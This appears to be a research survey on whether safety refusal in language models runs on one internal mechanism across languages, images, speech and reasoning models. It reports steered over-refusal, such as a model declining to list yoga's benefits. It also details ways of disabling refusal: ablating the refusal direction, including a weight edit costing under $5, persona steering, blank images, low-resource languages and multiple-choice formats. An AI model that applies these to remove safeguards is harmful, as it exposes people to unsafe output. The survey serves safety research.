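# Whether safety behaviours share one internal mechanism across modalities and reasoning training

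## What refusal is inside a model, and what sharing a mechanism would mean

Refusal in a language model means declining a request, usually because the model treats it as harmful. Developers deliberately train chat models to do this. They first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on conversations until it answers ordinary questions and refuses requests for malware or help with identity theft. Most of this safety training uses text. Developers later modify many models by attaching a component that takes in images or speech, or by training them to write out long reasoning before answering. The modified model may refuse using the mechanism the text model already had or a new one, and how much safety work developers must repeat depends on which it uses.

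Safety training is hard to repeat for each kind of input because it requires examples of harmful requests, and harmful images and videos are harder to collect than harmful text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal models therefore typically inherit their safety from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own. If refusal runs on one mechanism, a repair made in text should work for every kind of input; otherwise, the problem has to be solved again for each one.

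### How a model gets from prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

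x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. The addition is convenient for studying refusal because a researcher can stop the computation halfway, read the vector at some position, subtract something from it, then resume the computation and see what changes. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again.

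In an ordinary chat model, the template puts only a few fixed marker tokens between the user's request and the answer. The answer then opens with something like "I cannot" or "Sure, here is", so by the last marker token the residual stream must already contain whatever leads the model to refuse or comply.

### Adding images, speech and reasoning

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, usually has three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model, which is called the backbone. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clean example. Its image encoder, with about 400 million parameters, cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. The projector, with 50 million parameters, maps every patch vector into the space where the backbone keeps its token vectors. The backbone,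 GLM-5.2 with 743 billion parameters, then reads the converted patches followed by the question, as if the patches were words. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, so every weight in the backbone stayed the same, including the ones behind refusal. Training therefore could not create a new refusal mechanism in the backbone, but it is still an open question whether image vectors trigger the existing one.

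Image tokens do at least become more like text tokens in later layers. Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, near the top of the stack. But image and text tokens can be similar on average even if the model represents a harmful photograph differently from a harmful sentence.

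Most current models are more complicated, because their developers update the encoder and the language model together. According to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is first trained alone, and then the encoder, projector and backbone are all trained on questions about images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. It also adds features from several encoder layers to several backbone layers, so image information enters the backbone at more than one depth. A few models have no text-only ancestor. Gemma 3's backbone, for example, was trained on images from the start. In any model whose backbone was updated during training on images, image-specific safety mechanisms could have formed inside the backbone.

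Speech models follow the same pattern. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) reports that most of them chain a speech encoder, an adaptor (the projector's counterpart), a core language model and a decoder. The system in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) keeps its speech encoder frozen and starts its language model from a text-only Qwen2.5. Designs vary in the same way as they do for images. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) lists some that fine-tune the language model for speech and others that leave it frozen and train a light projector, while some recent models take speech natively.

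Reasoning training changes a model's output rather than its input. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its response to the user. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that refusal in a chat model has to be determined at the boundary between prompt and response, but in a reasoning model it could be determined before the trace starts, at any sentence within the trace, or at the step from trace to response.

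How a model learned to reason matters too, and the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied were not all trained the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a distilled model. Its makers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, with no documented safety training of its own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made the same way, and Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger Qwen3 model. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall and apply written safety rules in its trace. These differences in training make it unlikely that refusal is in the same state in all four models.

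### The refusal direction

Much of the later work starts from one result about text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the residual streams of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at the marker tokens after the instruction, and averaged. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

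r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This calculation is usually called difference in means. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so r also separates refused requests from answered ones. D'Incà and colleagues make this separation explicit by keeping only prompts that the model actually refused or answered.

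Every layer and marker position gives its own r. Arditi and colleagues used held-out prompts to choose the vector whose removal lowered refusal the most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it had to leave the output on harmless requests almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Without the last condition, the search might return a direction that only represents the word "I" in "I cannot", and removing it would stop refusals just by blocking that word.

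Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the average refused prompt sits at (3, 1) and the average answered prompt at (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0), and the unit direction r̂, which has the same heading and length 1, is (1, 0). Ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along r̂:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

If x = (2.5, 4), its dot product with (1, 0) is 2.5, so ablation subtracts (2.5, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The second coordinate, which might encode the topic of the request, doesn't change. Steering instead adds r, so a harmless prompt at (1, 4) moves to (3, 4), where its first coordinate matches that of the average refused prompt. Ablation sets every prompt's first coordinate to 0, so it doesn't move a refused prompt to where the answered prompts are, which is at 1 on that axis.

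Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, and added it at a single layer. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. With the direction ablated, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article claiming that a president was addicted to heroin. With the direction added, the models refused harmless requests, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The team could also make the ablation permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of requests, against 7% for the original. The edited Llama-2 7B reached only 23% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions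 that precede the conversation) and 80% without it. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Barez and colleagues count a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation is a fair test of necessity. Steering is a weaker test of sufficiency than this definition demands, because the rest of the model keeps running. It shows that adding r is enough in an otherwise working network. An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, since a redundant copy elsewhere in the model may have taken over.

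Even if a direction cleanly turns refusal up and down, it need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example of this trap. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and allowed that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead. They could not have distinguished these possibilities from their data, because the harmful prompts and the refused prompts were nearly the same. The direction r therefore mixes refusal with harm recognition (the model's internal registering that a request is harmful), and later studies have separated several components of this mixture even in text.

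### Readable is not the same as used

Interventions are laborious, so many studies train a probe instead. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts some property of the input, such as whether the request is harmful. A good score shows only that the activations contain this information. As the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stressed, the probe is trained separately from the model, so the model may not use the information the probe finds. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

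*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. The study took a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, to list the features the probe relies on most and those to which the model's own true-or-false answer is most sensitive. The lists overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The study covered one model and one task. The probe was a good one, and its overall direction does influence behaviour, but most of the features it relied on mattered little to the model's answer.

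*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. It used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and observing the output. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even where probes recovered little about the count.

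The most common overclaim about refusal across modalities is to treat a shared representation of harm as a shared refusal mechanism. Suppose a probe trained on harmful sentences also identifies harmful photographs. This suggests that the model represents harm similarly in text and images, which is useful to know. But the model may still answer the request in the photograph, because nothing downstream connects this representation to refusal.

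### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations, features and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Refusal in two settings can share all of that organisation, part of it, or none.

The one-mechanism hypothesis is that the text model's refusal mechanism handles every type of input and survives every kind of training. The backbone would represent a harmful image much as it represents a harmful sentence, and the same later steps would process both. Research outside safety gives the idea general support. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that language models represent inputs with similar meanings near one another, whatever their language or modality, by analogy with a theory that specialised brain regions feed one central hub.

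Under the shared-last-stage hypothesis, a single mechanism produces the refusal, and each modality or style of reasoning reaches it by its own route. A harmful sentence, a harmful photograph and a reasoning trace that identifies a possible harm would each need different processing before they push the residual stream towards refusal. If the route for photographs works poorly, the model would answer a harmful photograph even though its refusal mechanism works.

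Under the separate-mechanisms hypothesis, refusal in the different settings shares no important mechanism. Refusing a photograph would depend on features that text refusal doesn't use, and a reasoning model might refuse because of what it wrote in its reasoning trace, regardless of its activations along the old refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, harmful text moves activations along the first axis, and harmful images might move them along the second. Ablating (1, 0) would then leave the difference between harmful and harmless images unchanged.

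Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* whether the backbone uses the same localised safety neurons for visual harm as for text, or whether there is a separate visual mechanism. What each possibility predicts depends on the type of experiment.

| Experiment | One mechanism | Shared last stage | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the text refusal direction | Refusal falls in every setting | Refusal falls in every setting, if the direction belongs to the last stage | Refusal falls for text only |
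| Steering with the text refusal direction | Refusal rises in every setting | Refusal rises in every setting, even where the model misses the harm | No dependable effect outside text |
| Searching for neurons and attention heads | The same components turn up everywhere | Components overlap near the answer and differ earlier | Little overlap anywhere |
| Moving an attack to another setting | It works there too | It works if it suppresses the last stage, and fails if it only blocks one route | It fails |
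| Repairing safety in text | The repair holds everywhere | It holds wherever the harm signal gets through | Each setting needs its own repair |

Ablation and steering, the most common experiments, cannot easily distinguish one mechanism from a shared last stage. Under both hypotheses, the refusal direction is downstream of everything else, so the text direction should also work on images. To tell them apart, we need evidence from earlier in the computation, or a case where the last stage works and the model still fails. Steering is also weak evidence against separate mechanisms. A backbone trained on images still contains its text mechanism, and a strong enough push along r might activate it during an image prompt even if images never normally use it. Ablation is a better test for separate mechanisms because removing r should impair only what depends on r, but if refusal survives, a backup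 may have taken over.

Component searches can also miss backups. Li and colleagues point out that when a researcher silences one safety neuron, others can compensate, an effect known as self-repair, so a single-pass search will miss some of the safety neurons. Overlap between components is also hard to interpret, because different components can do the same job. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the components that three vision-language models use for matched tasks in text and images, such as counting words in a list and counting objects in a picture. On average, only 18% of the components were common to both. The overlap was just 12% for the components that process the question and 38% for those that generate the answer, yet swapping either group between the text and image tasks reduced performance only a little. Swapping the components that process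 the list or the picture lowered performance to the level of a random swap.

Those tasks have nothing to do with safety, but the result looks a lot like separate routes leading to a shared last stage. It also distinguishes two senses in which a mechanism can be shared. Sharing is structural when the same neurons are used, and functional when different neurons do interchangeable work. A search that finds different safety neurons for text and images rules out only structural sharing.

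Attack transfer is also ambiguous evidence about whether two settings share a mechanism. A jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, may transfer because both settings use the same mechanism, or because two distinct mechanisms were learned from similar data and have the same weakness. It may fail to transfer because it was tuned to pixels and the other setting has none.

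Repairs come closest to the practical question, but their results can mislead. If developers strengthen refusal in text and the model then refuses more harmful photographs, the last stage is probably shared. But a stronger last stage doesn't help if the model cannot recognise the harm in a photograph, and strengthening it further makes the model refuse harmless photographs too. A test that uses only harmful photographs will count this over-refusal as progress. A single mechanism would also have a drawback for developers. If one edit to the weights, costing less than $5, can remove refusal from a text model, then under the one-mechanism hypothesis the same edit removes it for images, speech and reasoning as well.

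## Whether refusal is one mechanism even in text

Asking whether images share the text model's refusal mechanism makes sense only if the text model has a single mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal of harmful requests in English. But models also refuse in other languages and for other reasons, and later researchers have split that direction into parts. We should therefore compare the overlap between text and images or speech with the overlap between different kinds of text refusal. If two kinds of text refusal overlap only partly, a partial overlap between text and images is poor evidence for a separate visual mechanism.

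### Recognising harm and refusing

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found mixes harm recognition with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by taking the harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from activations at the marker tokens after it. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made models treat them as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

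To read that judgement, the team asked the model whether the instruction was harmful and had it reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the refusal direction favours "No", while steering along the harmfulness direction favours "Certainly". The "No" could also be a refusal to answer the question. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues said that without the fixed wording, a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignores the question and declines. Still, the refusal direction clearly doesn't work by making the model judge the request harmful, since that would favour "Certainly". The team also found the reverse of a jailbreak, where a model internally judges an instruction harmless but refuses it anyway.

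A harm direction read at the end of the instruction can partly track how the prompt ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) fitted such a direction in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the readings along it depended largely on which token ended the instruction, since the harmful and harmless prompts tended to end differently. This doesn't undermine the steering results of Zhao and colleagues, because a direction that only tracked endings should not change what a model judges to be harmful. But it does mean that a harm direction is hard to trust if nobody has tested it by steering.

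### Many directions that control one behaviour

Refusal, apart from harm recognition, also has more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to reduce an error, instead of averaging activations. They penalised a vector if ablating it failed to make the model answer harmful prompts, if adding it failed to make the model refuse harmless ones, or if ablating it changed the output on harmless prompts.

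They then looked for whole regions in which every direction passes these tests. Such a region is a cone, built from basis vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, so (3, 1) and (1, 2) control refusal too. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

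Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. If an MLP in layer 15 reads the first direction and writes the second, ablating the first also removes the second, even though their cosine is 0. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations along the other unchanged across layers. They found several refusal directions that meet it.

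The search accepts any direction that switches refusal on and off, so it shows how someone could control refusal but is weaker evidence of which directions the model uses on ordinary prompts. If one text direction fails to transfer to images, others in the cone might still transfer.

### Refusing for different reasons

Models refuse to write malware, but they also refuse to open files they cannot read or to answer incomplete questions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and over-refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to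 0. Directions fitted on separate samples from the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

Steering the models harder along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal, until the models refused almost everything. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but any two directions will look alike once a model refuses everything. At a weaker setting, the trade-offs differed. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person and the direction for over-refusal both brought refusal of harmful prompts to 95%, but over-refusal was 38% with the first and 65% with the second. The reasons Gemma gave for refusing also differed. It always cited its own limitations when steered along the first direction, and always raised a moral or safety objection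 when steered along the direction for inappropriate topics.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues pooled refused prompts from all 11 categories and removed one category's direction at a time. No single direction stopped more than 14% of the refusals in Gemma or 39% in Llama. In Qwen, single directions stopped between 1% and 74%. A direction fitted on a mixture of all the categories stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

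This could happen, for example, if each category's direction were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. Any two directions would then have a cosine of 0.5, and ablating one would remove only half of the shared part. Averaging all 11 directions would shrink the category-specific parts relative to the shared part, so ablating the average would remove eleven twelfths of the shared part.

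Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part directly, using sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each of 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 features in Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11. The features found in only a few categories matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers.

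The overlap probably overstates how much of their mechanism the categories share. The team compared ten of the 11 categories with the same pool of harmless prompts, and it read the features just before the response, where separate pathways may already have merged.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. A model might refuse to give a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal, plus a minimally edited, answerable version of both. They tested three chat models and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

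The knowledge and safety directions agreed most at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. In the upper layers, the knowledge direction aligned with representations of uncertainty and the safety direction with representations of policy. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The probe and cosine results are consistent with that account but are not causal evidence for it.

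### Why cosine similarity is not enough

A cosine of 0.5 between two difference-in-means refusal directions is weak evidence of sharing if both were computed against the same harmless prompts. Both directions then start from the same point, the harmless average. If that average and the averages of the two refused sets are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. This holds even if the refused sets have nothing in common except that neither is the harmless set. The cosine between random directions, usually within a few hundredths of 0 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, is therefore the wrong baseline. The typical values that Joad and colleagues report are around 0.5, so their case for a shared part depends on the ablations. Son and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls.

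Some figures also only restate the cosine between two directions. Son and colleagues report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the common direction midway between them. For two unit vectors with cosine c, that projection is always √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the vectors are orthogonal.

Comparing directions between models is also difficult because it requires a map between their activation spaces. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, fitted linear maps between pairs of models, including one from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a running state instead of attention. They fitted the maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and the mapped directions tended towards the target model's refusal direction even when the original directions had nothing to do with refusal. A mapped random direction could reach a cosine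 of 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

In Falcon-Mamba, ablating the refusal direction mapped from Llama raised the rate of unsafe answers from 10.5% to 36.5%, close to the 41.5% from ablating Falcon-Mamba's own direction. As a control, ablating a mapped random direction, with any component along Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction removed, gave a rate of 9.0%. This behavioural effect is much better evidence of a shared representation than any cosine similarity.

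The cosine between two directions can depend on where researchers read the activations. In Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan compared the refusal direction with the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a prompt. The cosine was 0.74 in the residual stream and −0.11 at the output of attention, before the model adds that output to the stream.

### A persona can block refusal

A low cosine between two directions does not prove that they work separately either. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, fitted a direction for a compliant persona, meaning the character a model adopts when instructions tell it to comply. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet adding the persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0%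 to 31.9%. However, 56% of Llama's steered answers were degenerate text, so much of the lost refusal did not become useful help for an attacker.

After Zhong and Li added the persona direction to Llama at layer 20, removing it at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. This result is more informative than the 96.8% they emphasise, which came from removing the direction at layer 20 and so only cancelled the addition. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona direction was added, barely helped, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought refusals back to 65.5%. The persona therefore seems to block a refusal signal that the model has already computed.

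This shows that a persona can override refusal when researchers steer the model strongly enough toward that persona. It is less clear whether ordinary refusals depend on the persona, because Zhong and Li only removed the persona direction from models they had first steered along it. A refusal signal shared by every modality could still fail to produce a refusal if something later in the network blocks it.

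### The same request in another language

Changing the language of a request is the closest thing within text to changing its modality, because the request takes a different form and some languages get far less safety training than others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions fitted in German, Chinese or Thai worked as well, with compliance near or above 90% in nearly every case. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

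Refusal rates still varied by language. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less well outside English, which leaves a weaker signal for refusal.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on three more: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English. Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from about 24% to 99%, and adding it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with 88% and 92% of harmful requests, and adding the English direction lowered these rates to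 41% and 43%. The refusal mechanism can thus work in Bashkir, but Bashkir prompts seldom activate it.

The reverse transfer was much weaker. Because compliance in some languages starts near the ceiling, Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that an ablation fills:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no useful effect in either language. But ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63, so Ivanova's conclusion that these directions fail everywhere is too strong for Tajik. Still, when a model answers about nine in ten harmful requests in a language, there are few refusals from which to fit a direction. The same problem will affect directions fitted on images that a model rarely refuses.

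In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined where refusal fails in three models across 18 languages. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, although probes could still detect harm well in Swahili and similarly resourced languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, probe performance fell close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues therefore distinguish languages in which the model stops representing the harm from those in which it represents the harm too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Probes alone can't prove this, but the Bashkir steering result also suggests that the refusal mechanism works but receives too little input.

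Changing a question's format can have the same effect, even when the language stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of them as open questions but almost none as multiple choice. For questions it usually refused in the open format, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction fell from about 0.11 to under 0.04 in multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. This effect on activations was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. Researchers who move a question into an image and also change its format could easily mistake a format effect for a modality effect.

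### What "the text mechanism" can mean

The text mechanism is best understood as a shared stage between finding a reason to refuse and wording the reply. Several directions control this stage, and some languages and reasons for refusing activate it more reliably than others. The term "text mechanism" shouldn't refer to a single vector or to the whole path from prompt to refusal, because neither is shared across all text.

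The fair comparison for images and speech is another language in the same model. If ablating the English refusal direction stops refusals of harmful photographs about as reliably as it stops refusals in German, refusals of photographs depend on the shared stage. If the model refuses few harmful photographs but adding the direction makes it refuse them, as in Bashkir, the failure probably occurs between the photograph and that stage.

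## Comparing the activations that text and images produce

Images may prevent refusal in the same way that requests in Bashkir do, by giving a working refusal mechanism too little input. To test this, several groups have given vision-language models a harmful request as text, then the same request with an image, and compared the activations.

### Blank images weaken refusal

The simplest comparison keeps the harmful text the same and adds an unrelated image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) paired each of 1,110 harmful written requests with a harmless photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model built on the language model Vicuna, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests without the photograph and 61.5% with it. When a caption replaced the photograph, the rate was 5.5%. The content of the photograph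 mattered little, since the rate was 56.9% with a blank image and 57.2% with a photograph covered in noise.

Other datasets show smaller effects in the same model. In *VLM-Guard* (2025), a blank image raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 15% to 34%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase of 28.13% on the HADES dataset.

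Liu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to plot the activations at the last token of the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, prompts with images formed a separate cluster from prompts without them. In a similar plot in *VLM-Guard*, harmful and harmless requests are well separated without an image and mixed together with a blank one. These plots are only suggestive, because two groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the other four thousand, and it isn't surprising that adding hundreds of image tokens changes the activations. The more important question is whether the change moves requests along the refusal direction.

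### The modality offset

The modality offset is the average change in activations from adding an image. The two-dimensional example shows how this offset could stop refusals. The average refused prompt had a first coordinate of 3 and the average answered prompt had 1, so we can place the boundary between refusing and answering halfway, at 2. If an image shifts every activation by −1.5 along this axis, a harmful request at 3 moves to 1.5, which is on the harmless side, and the model answers it.

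The refusal direction still works in this case. A harmless request moves from 1 to −0.5, so the two requests are still 2 apart, and adding r = (2, 0) moves the harmful one from 1.5 to 3.5, where the model refuses again. The failure is therefore consistent with a shared mechanism that receives the wrong input. But the model would also answer if the image hid the harm, or if the model represented visual harm along a different axis.

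| Effect of the image | Harmful request, first coordinate | Harmless request, first coordinate | Text boundary at 2 | New probe trained on image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Separates them | Separates them |
| Offset of −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Both on the harmless side | Separates them |
| Harm not registered | 1 | 1 | Both on the harmless side | Cannot separate them |
| Harm represented only on the second axis | 1 | 1 | Both on the harmless side | Separates them, using the second axis |

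Liu and colleagues tested the offset explanation by subtracting it. For each request, they measured how a meaningless image changed the activation at the last token, and removed that change at every layer:

x′ = x(request, image) − [x(request, blank image) − x(request alone)]

Unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. This is good evidence that the shift causes the failure, especially because the calculation uses no labels for which requests are harmful. The fall for blank images, from 56.9% to 1.2%, is much less informative. If the image is blank, two terms cancel and x′ is just the activation for the text alone, so the model should refuse about as often as it does without an image. The correction also removes the whole difference between the two activations, not only the part along the refusal direction, so it doesn't show which part causes the failure.

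### Harm in the words or in the picture

In all of these experiments, the harmful content was in the text. They show that an image can interfere with the refusal of a written request, but not whether a harmful image activates the same mechanism.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied prompts that depend on a picture, such as a request for instructions to make "this product" next to a picture of a bomb, and compared them with versions that replaced the picture with a caption. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, probes trained and tested on the text versions distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, while probes trained and tested on the image versions reached about 65%. The text-trained probe classified about 95% of the harmless image prompts and 70% of the harmful ones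 as safe.

Zou and colleagues conclude that images shift activations towards the side that the model treats as safe. That explains the text probe's errors, but not why the new probe, trained on image prompts, reached only 65% accuracy. If the image only added an offset, the new probe would find a boundary at 0.5 instead of 2 and work as well as before. Its low accuracy means that harmful and harmless image prompts overlap, so much of the apparent shift may come from the model failing to recognise harm in the picture. This is more likely because a vision-language model wrote the captions with the request in view, so the text version already identified the dangerous object.

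The same team compared the change in activations that an image causes with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for prompts that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for prompts that the model refused, which connects the shift to behaviour. The cosine was also positive for blank images, but a positive value alone is weak evidence because both vectors start from the average of the harmful text prompts. This shared starting point inflates the cosine, just as a shared set of harmless prompts does for refusal directions.

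Wei and colleagues object to this design because it changes the wording along with the modality, and because a picture can show a bomb more easily than fraud. They kept the harmful wording in the text and added related images, giving 7,290 harmful prompts. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, probes on the middle and late layers almost perfectly separated harmless prompts, harmful prompts the models refused, and harmful prompts they answered. The harmful answers also often contained warnings. Wei and colleagues infer that the models detect the harm but enter a distinct state in which they fail to refuse.

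Some of this separation would appear whatever the mechanism, because prompts that lead to "I cannot" and prompts that lead to "Sure" must produce different activations at the last token by the late layers. The harmless prompts also came from a general instruction dataset with other topics and other kinds of images, so a probe could identify them without using harm. The evidence from warnings is imprecise too, because the keywords that counted as a warning included "please note that" and "it is essential to".

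The interventions in the same study are more convincing. Wei and colleagues used harmful prompts with images and defined a jailbreak direction as the average activation on prompts the model answered minus the average on those it refused. They then measured how far each image had moved a prompt's activation along this direction and removed that movement where it was large. On HADES, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. When they added the jailbreak direction to the activations of harmful prompts that the model had refused, it gave harmful answers to 68% to 80% of them, depending on the strength of the addition. Adding a random direction produced harmful answers to at most 1.6%.

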